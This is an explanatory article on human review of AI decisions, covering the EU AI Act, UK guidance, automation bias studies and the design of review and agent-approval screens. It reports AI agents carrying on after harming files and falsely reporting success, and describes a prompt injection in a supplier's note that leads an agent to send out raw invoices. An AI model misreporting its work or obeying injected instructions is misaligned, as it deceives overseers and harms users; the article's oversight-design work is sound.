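# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions: what to show reviewers, how long to give them, and what to do when there are too many cases

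## What human review of an AI decision is, and how it fails

Human review of an AI decision means that a person checks what an AI system proposes before, or sometimes after, it affects someone. The system might recommend approving a loan, rejecting a job applicant or refusing to pay for an operation, and the reviewer has the authority to accept, change or stop that recommendation. Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and public agencies use human review. So do companies that run AI agents (systems that carry out actions on a computer themselves), usually before an agent takes a step that would be hard to undo. The main purpose is to catch the model's mistakes, but some research so far suggests that reviewers catch fewer of them than one would hope.

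### One case from start to finish

A health insurer might use a model to screen requests for medical care. A doctor asks the insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The model processes the request, the patient's record and the insurer's coverage rules, and recommends refusal because it finds no sign that the patient tried physiotherapy first. The request and the recommendation now form a case, which joins a queue, and so far the patient has only had to wait.

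Some hours later a reviewer opens the case. The screen shows the recommendation, perhaps a figure for the model's confidence, and a rationale, which lists reasons for the recommendation that need not be the ones that produced it. The reviewer can open the patient's full record with one click. Suppose the record contains the physiotherapy notes, in a scanned letter that the model failed to read. If the reviewer opens the letter, they will change the refusal to an approval. If they instead read the rationale, find it sensible and click "accept", the refusal becomes the insurer's decision, and the case is still recorded as reviewed.

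The insurer could also let refusals take effect at once and have a person review only those that patients appeal, or let every recommendation take effect and have someone check a sample at the end of the month. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) groups review before a decision takes effect with review on appeal as "ex-post" oversight, to distinguish both from the "ex-ante" work of programming the system correctly. The timing still matters a great deal to the patient. An appeal helps only people who suspect an error and have the energy to contest it, and nobody appeals when the model wrongly grants a request. Checking a sample catches both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals and lets the insurer estimate how common they are, but it doesn't help patients outside the sample, and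 corrections come late for those in it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. This requires a person to spend time on every case.

### What the law asks for

In the EU the relevant text is Article 14 of the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, and it covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider (the firm that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

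- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires human oversight measures to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The article sets no other numerical requirements, such as a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

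The AI Act makes the provider responsible for making reviewers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that many of the causes are controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. These include workload, tiredness, training and whether reviewers answer for the outcome. The deployer's own duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. In the insurer's case, the software vendor could put a warning banner on the screen while the insurer decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a warning like this as enough to meet their duty.

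As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. The aim was to have the necessary standards and support measures in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before the new date comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private insurer that buys its model in 2027 and does not substantially modify it could therefore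 use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has had to define when a person's part in a decision counts as meaningful, which Article 14 leaves fairly open. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), the person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate does not meet this test. An organisation may still make solely automated decisions, but it must then provide people with a set of legal safeguards.

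The ICO looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, and most of the employers thought their decisions were not solely automated. Their tools scored each candidate's suitability, and hiring managers then chose whom to take forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers these red rejections solely automated decisions, even though the manager formally makes them.

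The same recruitment round can therefore pass the test for one candidate and fail it for another, and it tends to fail for candidates the model has marked down. The ICO wants employers either to apply the safeguards or to make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate.

Lack of time probably only partly explains this kind of behaviour. The EDPS notes that reviewers with the formal power to override may hold back because they fear the consequences if the recommendation turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to dispute the output of a system that works on specialised data. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one.

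### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It predates modern AI and is well documented in aviation. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting correct ones. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation never under-relies but over-relies whenever the model is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that measures against automation bias could overcorrect, leading reviewers to discount good advice and lose the benefit of having the system.

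A wrong AI suggestion can lead even very experienced reviewers to the wrong answer. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, and the radiologists then chose one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

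These figures have limitations. The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that publishes the journal. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions also did not come from a real AI, and for this reason *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the numbers directly to practice.

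In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately loaded the set with the AI's mistakes by including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had flagged. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

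In contrast, readers did better with the AI on healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% alone. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked parts of an image were clear and stopped raising suspicions of their own there, which would help when the patient was healthy and hurt when the AI had missed a cancer. The experiment was a small pilot and cannot confirm this explanation. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says the researchers suggest that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss a false alarm, but avoid adding more prompts. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

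Some reviewers did better in other experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, the share of readings marked as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied screening in which a second reader checks a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.

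AI support doesn't have to make radiologists worse overall. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary by the breast radiologist Pesapane, discusses the experiment by Taib and colleagues alongside one from the following week, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate toward that of breast specialists. A model that is usually right can improve the average result even if radiologists follow it too readily. The harm occurs in the cases where the model is wrong, which are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

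Gaudeul and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied a different kind of wrong recommendation, one that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group using it that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

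Even with the warning, the generic model was no less influential than the fair one. But the professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when the two applicants' grades clearly differed, they picked the applicant the model ranked higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever one they had, although the researchers had trained both models on the same pool of applicants, which probably makes the models look better than they are. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

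The professionals in this experiment often overrode the model, but few of their overrides helped remove its bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italian applicants. They overrode the fair model to choose the kind of candidate they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

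The two lines of research are hard to combine into a single rate at which reviewers fail, because they study different kinds of decisions. A radiologist reading a difficult image uses expert judgement to find a correct answer, while someone choosing between two strangers on six characteristics relies mostly on preferences. In both cases, people had full authority to change the recommendations but often did not change the right ones.

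### The insurer in numbers

Suppose the imaginary insurer has to review 600 requests for medical care each day. It has ten reviewers, who each spend seven hours a day on reviews and six minutes on each case. Together they have 4,200 minutes a day, enough for 700 cases, so they could handle 100 more cases than they receive.

The model is wrong in 5% of cases, or 30 a day. In some, it recommends refusing care that the patient should have, and in others, it recommends approving care that the insurer should refuse. The reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they change, is 60%, so they correct 18 errors a day and the other 12 take effect. For simplicity, suppose they never change a right recommendation. Reviewing the day's 600 cases takes 60 hours, so each correction takes three hours and twenty minutes of review time on average.

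A catch rate of 60% is rather generous by the standard of the mammography experiments. If the insurer's reviewers did only as well as the very experienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who reached the correct answer in 45.5% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, they would correct about 14 of the 30 errors and let 16 through. At the inexperienced readers' 19.8% they would correct six. (The comparison is loose, since a reader could also reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong category.)

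Errors are also rarer in the reviewers' working day than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and this difference may matter. In the experiment, 12 of the last 40 mammograms came with wrong suggestions. An insurance reviewer who handles 60 cases a day meets three errors, so accepting is right 57 times out of 60, and a habit of accepting will feel like good judgement nearly all day. The insurer can't correct that impression from its records, because a missed error and a rightly accepted recommendation look the same in them. To find out that the catch rate is 60%, the insurer would need cases where it already knows the answer.

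## Showing reviewers the model's reasons

The insurer's reviewers let 12 wrong recommendations through each day. Showing reviewers the model's reasons, so that they can spot bad ones, has helped less than hoped in experiments so far. Written reasons often make people agree with the model more, including when it is wrong. They seem most useful when reviewers can check them quickly.

### What the screen can show

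For the knee scan, the insurer could choose among several displays:

- no rationale: the screen shows only "refuse", perhaps with a confidence figure
- highlighted factors: the screen marks the parts of the record that weighed most, such as an empty physiotherapy field
- written reasons: a paragraph explains that the coverage rules call for physiotherapy before a scan and that the record contains none
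- links to evidence: each reason is one line long and opens the coverage rule or the page of the record that supports it
- arguments on both sides: a reason to approve the scan appears next to the reason to refuse it

The insurer can combine these. It could also add a counterfactual explanation, such as that the model would have recommended approval if the record had contained six weeks of physiotherapy.

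### Why a rationale may not be the real reason

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each new word depends on the text so far. If the model writes "refuse" before its reasons, the reasons depend on that word and can't have caused it. If the reasons come first, they influence the recommendation, but so does everything else in the input. A patient's postcode could make the model more likely to recommend refusal even though its stated reasons mention only physiotherapy.

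In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write out step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation and finally a score. They still caution that the same input may get a different evaluation on another run, and that the reasoning is not a trace of how the model decided. *The Illusion of Rationale* (2026), an article on management decisions, calls the second problem "plausible unfaithfulness".

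Reading the text more carefully may not help. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether a model had followed its instructions on how to work, had followed them partly or had only claimed to. The volunteers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority did not correctly identify any of the 15 responses in which the model had complied. The test was small and deliberately difficult, and it concerned the model's account of its process rather than its reasons for a recommendation, but a reviewer who sees only the rationale is in much the same position.

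With AI agents, researchers can sometimes compare an agent's account with what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent erased a file and, just afterwards, reported that no problems had occurred. People presumably post about the worst incidents, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents misreport their work in general.

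Highlighted factors have a related weakness. The software usually estimates them after the fact, by approximating how the model's output depends on each part of the input. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, points out that this approximation may be incomplete or even misleading.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the reviewer can check it. For example, the reviewer can check whether the patient has had physiotherapy, regardless of how the model reached its decision. A faithful rationale can also be wrong. In the knee case, the model found no physiotherapy because it could not read the scanned letter. Reviewers are therefore safer treating the rationale as a set of claims about the case than as a report on how the model works. Those claims also add less than they seem to when the reviewer has read the same record. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI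 Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that researchers at MIT found decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

### A field experiment on written reasons

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, screens out about half of its applications before outside judges see the rest. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used this task to separate the effect of an AI recommendation from the effect of the reasons given with it.

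The study used 48 submissions drawn at random from the 531 in a 2024 competition on health equity. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one on five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three of these as factual: whether the project has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the competition's question and whether it uses technology. The other two are more a matter of opinion. One of them is whether the submission is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

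The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions, either alone, with the model's recommendation, or with the recommendation and around 200 words of written reasons. Each evaluator worked in two of these three conditions, chosen at random. They could always read the full submission, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

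The researchers first looked at how often evaluators' decisions matched the model's recommendation, which evaluators working alone could not see:

| | Working alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Model recommended failing | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Model recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |

According to the conference paper's abstract, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. This probably means 19 percentage points, since the table shows agreement rising from 54% to 73% when evaluators saw the recommendation alone. Adding written reasons raised agreement by only two more points overall, and by about five where the model recommended failing a submission. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all.

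Written reasons influenced evaluators most when there was little to check. In their earlier analysis, Lane and colleagues found no clear difference between the two AI conditions when the model recommended passing a submission or failing it on factual grounds. When it recommended failing a submission on subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they were given written reasons, and experts were as susceptible as the students.

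More agreement can be good if the model is right. The researchers measured quality using experts' in-depth evaluations of the submissions. Both AI groups outperformed people working alone. But recommendations with written reasons did no better than recommendations alone, and the reasons may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

A newer version of the analysis is less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the recommendation alone improved decisions, but the recommendation with reasons did not. Evaluators who saw reasons rejected more submissions that the expert panel would have let through. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person notices a flawed recommendation and rightly goes against it. The two versions of the analysis disagree on whether people with written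 reasons do better than people without AI help, but both found that adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone.

Some evaluators did seem to benefit from the reasons. When the model recommended failing a submission on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around the screen more were more likely to override it, particularly if they were shown the model's written reasons. The reasons may have given them something specific to check, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

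The insurer should be a little careful about applying these results. Whether an idea deserves a second look is more a matter of opinion than whether a patient has had physiotherapy, and two and a half minutes is less than half the time the insurer's reviewers have. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models may well give better reasons, but their bad reasons may also be more persuasive.

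### When reasons help and when they mislead

Other experiments also find that written reasons do little for accuracy on average. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment, varied how persuasive the reasons were and found no meaningful difference in accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

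An average like this can hide large gains and losses. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was right, written reasons improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with reasons and by 14.6% without them. Physicians were harder to sway. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with reasons and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw reasons. A reviewer who knows the subject may therefore be able to use a rationale that would mislead a novice.

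SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports a larger difference, from experiments by Cohen and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its explanation and 37.5% when they saw only a confidence figure. The differences across the four kinds of support in that experiment fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), so the result is suggestive at best.

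Highlighting the factors behind a recommendation also has mixed effects. Matschak and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and varied whether they saw these factors. Seeing them made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation. But seeming more transparent was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to place responsibility on it, and both were associated with more such switches.

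Some people hope that highlighting the factors behind a prediction will expose a biased model. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which an AI system read 134,436 biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies, saw the words behind the AI's prediction and decided whether to override it. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research" or "schools". These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

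That result makes sense because the highlighted words gave participants a reason to suspect bias but did not show which predictions were wrong. A model can be right about a person even when it uses an irrelevant word, and relevant words don't guarantee a correct prediction. An organisation that finds a model using gender would do better to fix or withdraw it than to hope that reviewers will correct its mistakes one case at a time.

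Reviewers may also prefer not to know the model's reasons. In a lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when the explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were framed as purely financial. If an insurer pays reviewers by the number of cases they clear, they might also avoid explanations, simply because reading them takes time.

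*The effects of explanations on automation bias*, by Vered, Livni and colleagues, reports two experiments, one with Coloured Trails, a board game that researchers use to study decisions, and one with a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias in either experiment and sometimes increased it. They shortened the time people needed and often improved accuracy, although the benefits depended heavily on the context. These findings are compatible, since following a model that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if people accept more of its errors.

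### Recording a judgement first

The insurer could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded their own judgement. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that waits until reviewers have completed their own evaluation, then displays the model's beside it and highlights the differences. A reviewer who chose "approve" when the model recommended "refuse" at least knows there is a disagreement to look into.

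The best argument for the delay is that seeing an AI's answer straight away can make people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, even when people had not asked for it. Participants with AI were correct about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped, but people still declined to answer far less often than they did without AI.

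In the knee case, "I don't know" would be the ideal first reaction, because it would lead the reviewer to open the letter. The form for the first judgement should therefore offer "cannot tell yet" as well as "approve" and "refuse".

People don't necessarily stick to their first judgement, though. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had all participants decide alone before seeing the AI's answer. Doctors still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Since everyone judged first, the experiment can't show how much this step helped.

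Experts can also defer to an AI without quite noticing. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also changed how likely analysts were to switch from a side they had already taken, by an estimated 53 percentage points. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible. But if an insurer asks reviewers to type a reason for each decision, they may restate the model's rationale in their own words.

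How much time judging first adds depends on how reviewers work now. If their six minutes per case already include reading the record, the steps mainly change order, and entering the judgement adds a few seconds. If reviewers currently start from the rationale and look up only what it mentions, they will need considerably longer. The insurer's reviewers have 600 spare minutes a day, or one per case. If judging first adds more than that, the insurer could require it only when the model recommends refusal. It would then have to avoid telling reviewers how those cases were chosen, because otherwise the extra step would reveal the recommendation.

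### Reasons that are quick to check

People are more likely to check an explanation if checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as much work as reading the passage, and people tended to accept the AI's decision without doing either.

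This favours giving reviewers a one-line reason with a link rather than a paragraph of argument. The tool in *DOCUEVAL* attaches excerpts from the source document and the relevant policy clause to each conclusion, so that reviewers can check a claim without redoing the whole evaluation. The paper offers this as a design, which is not in itself evidence that reviewers catch more errors.

Links can save time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on approving AI agents' actions. One group saw a chronological log, and another saw the same facts organised around the action's consequence, with links to the supporting events. The median decision took 38.6 seconds with the log and 33.2 seconds with the linked version. If the insurer's reviewers take 20 seconds to open a linked page, the check adds 200 minutes a day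 over 600 cases, or less if it replaces a search through the record.

However, a link can lead only to something the model found, and the refusal of the knee scan was based on something it did not find. The screen should therefore also list the documents the model searched and the ones it could not read. A line such as "one scanned letter not read" would probably help this reviewer more than any account of the model's reasoning.

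### Counter-arguments when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether reasons against a recommendation help people who trust the AI too much. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they decided alone, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI, made a final decision and then learned the correct answer. They also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time in most experiments, and 64% of the time in a version that overstated its confidence.

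When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI added one or two counter-arguments, or reasons its answer might be wrong. At these times, over-reliance was 10 to 23% lower and final decisions were 8 to 20% more accurate than among participants who never saw counter-arguments. Showing counter-arguments on every problem helped less. With the overconfident AI, participants who always saw them did worse at times of high trust than those who never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-arguments less closely when the AI always shows them. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people.

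When trust was low (below 5), ordinary supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31%. So written reasons may help reviewers who reject the model's advice too readily, even if they are a poor default.

To make sure participants read the supporting reasons, the researchers made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. If the insurer showed counter-arguments with the same wait on every case, the waits would take 150 minutes a day, or 75 if it did so on half the cases. A quicker option is a pause with no new text. In the science task, a compulsory ten-second wait after the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, and on half the insurer's cases this would take 50 minutes a day.

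It is harder to know when a reviewer's trust is high. The researchers asked participants about their trust after every problem, and estimates based on behaviour alone were not accurate enough. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, which insurance reviewers rarely do. The insurer could ask reviewers to rate their trust at the start of each shift, but it is unclear whether such infrequent ratings would work as well.

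### What an AI agent's request should show

When an AI agent asks for approval, the reviewer often sees only the next command, which may not show everything it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a standard command to build a software project. If the project contains a malicious component, the command may also read the user's login key and change system settings. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even an attentive reviewer has little reason to refuse.

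An action that looks harmless by itself can also be harmful because of earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer would need to know what is in the file and what the user originally allowed.

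Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
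| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen would state, for instance, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller screens. Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence screen than with the short description.

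The statement of consequences should come from a record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own description, which can be unreliable. A separate monitor can keep this record, but it will miss things too. The one Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have seen no warning about the rest.

The request should also say whether the reviewer can undo the action. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% involved harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved harm that was easy to fix. A reviewer with limited time should spend it on actions that could cause permanent loss, but can't identify them from the command alone. Deleting a file, for example, may be disastrous unless there is a backup. Hossain and colleagues did not test a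 line about reversibility, so the argument for including one rests on these reports rather than on an experiment.

Sometimes the system can make the action reversible instead. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can take back a password that an attacker has already seen. The system still has to ask before allowing access to sensitive data.

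### A sample review screen

The screen below is for the knee scan, with its elements in the order the reviewer sees them. Some elements have stronger evidence than others, and none of these experiments tested them all together.

| Element | What the reviewer sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request and record | The doctor's request, the coverage rule and the full record, with the note "one scanned letter not read by the model" | Hossain and colleagues' screen shows gaps in the evidence as gaps, but they did not test this feature separately |
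| First judgement | "Approve", "refuse" or "cannot tell yet", before the recommendation appears | Indirect: Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know" |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with a bare recommendation outperformed those working alone |
| Reason with links | "The rule requires physiotherapy first. None found in the 14 pages searched", with links to the rule and the pages | Stanford HAI on explanations that are easier to check than the task; Lane and colleagues found no gain in quality from longer written reasons |
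| Reason for doubt | "The unread letter may describe earlier treatment", only if the reviewer's last trust rating was above 8 | Srinivasan and Thomason measured 10 to 23% less over-reliance, with trust ratings after every problem |
| Effect of accepting | "The patient receives a refusal today. After that, only an appeal can reverse it" | Hossain and colleagues on consequences and Zhong and colleagues on permanent losses, both for AI agents rather than insurance |
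| Final decision | "Approve" or "refuse", with the page of the record that supports it | Indirect: Herdagdelen and colleagues found that 77% of analysts repeated the agent's talking points, so a typed reason proves little |

Suppose that entering the first judgement takes 20 seconds, checking the linked page takes another 20, and half the cases come with a reason for doubt and a 15-second wait. The screen would then take up 475 of the insurer's 600 spare minutes each day. That would leave 125 minutes in total for all the cases that turn out to be harder than usual, unless the links save reviewers some of the time they now spend searching the record.

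## Showing reviewers how confident the model is

The sample screen shows "refuse" but not how likely that recommendation is to be right. A confidence figure could help reviewers spend their time on the doubtful cases. In experiments, such figures change which recommendations people accept but have seldom led to better decisions. The figure may be wrong, and even an accurate one adds little if reviewers struggle with the same cases as the model.

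### Where the figure comes from

A classifier is a model that picks from a fixed list of answers by giving each one a score. For the knee scan, it might give 80% to "refuse", 17% to "approve" and 3% to "ask the doctor for more information", and the screen would show 80%. Developers can get a similar figure from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true".

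A simpler method is to prompt the language model to give its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found these percentages less accurate than the internal probabilities. The insurer could also run the same case ten times and count how often the runs agree. That takes ten times as much computing, and if the model can't read the scanned letter, all ten runs may agree on the wrong answer.

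A prediction set is a list of the answers the model cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Suppose the insurer chooses an error rate of 10%. It takes 1,000 past cases that the model was not trained on and looks up the score the model gave the right answer in each. If that score was at least 15% in 900 of them, the cut-off is 15%, and the screen lists every answer that reaches it. For the knee scan, the list would be "refuse" and "approve". *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies this method to medical language models, using 30% of each dataset to set the cut-off and aiming for lists that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

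That 90% is an average over all cases, so the lists could be right much less often for one group of patients. It also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

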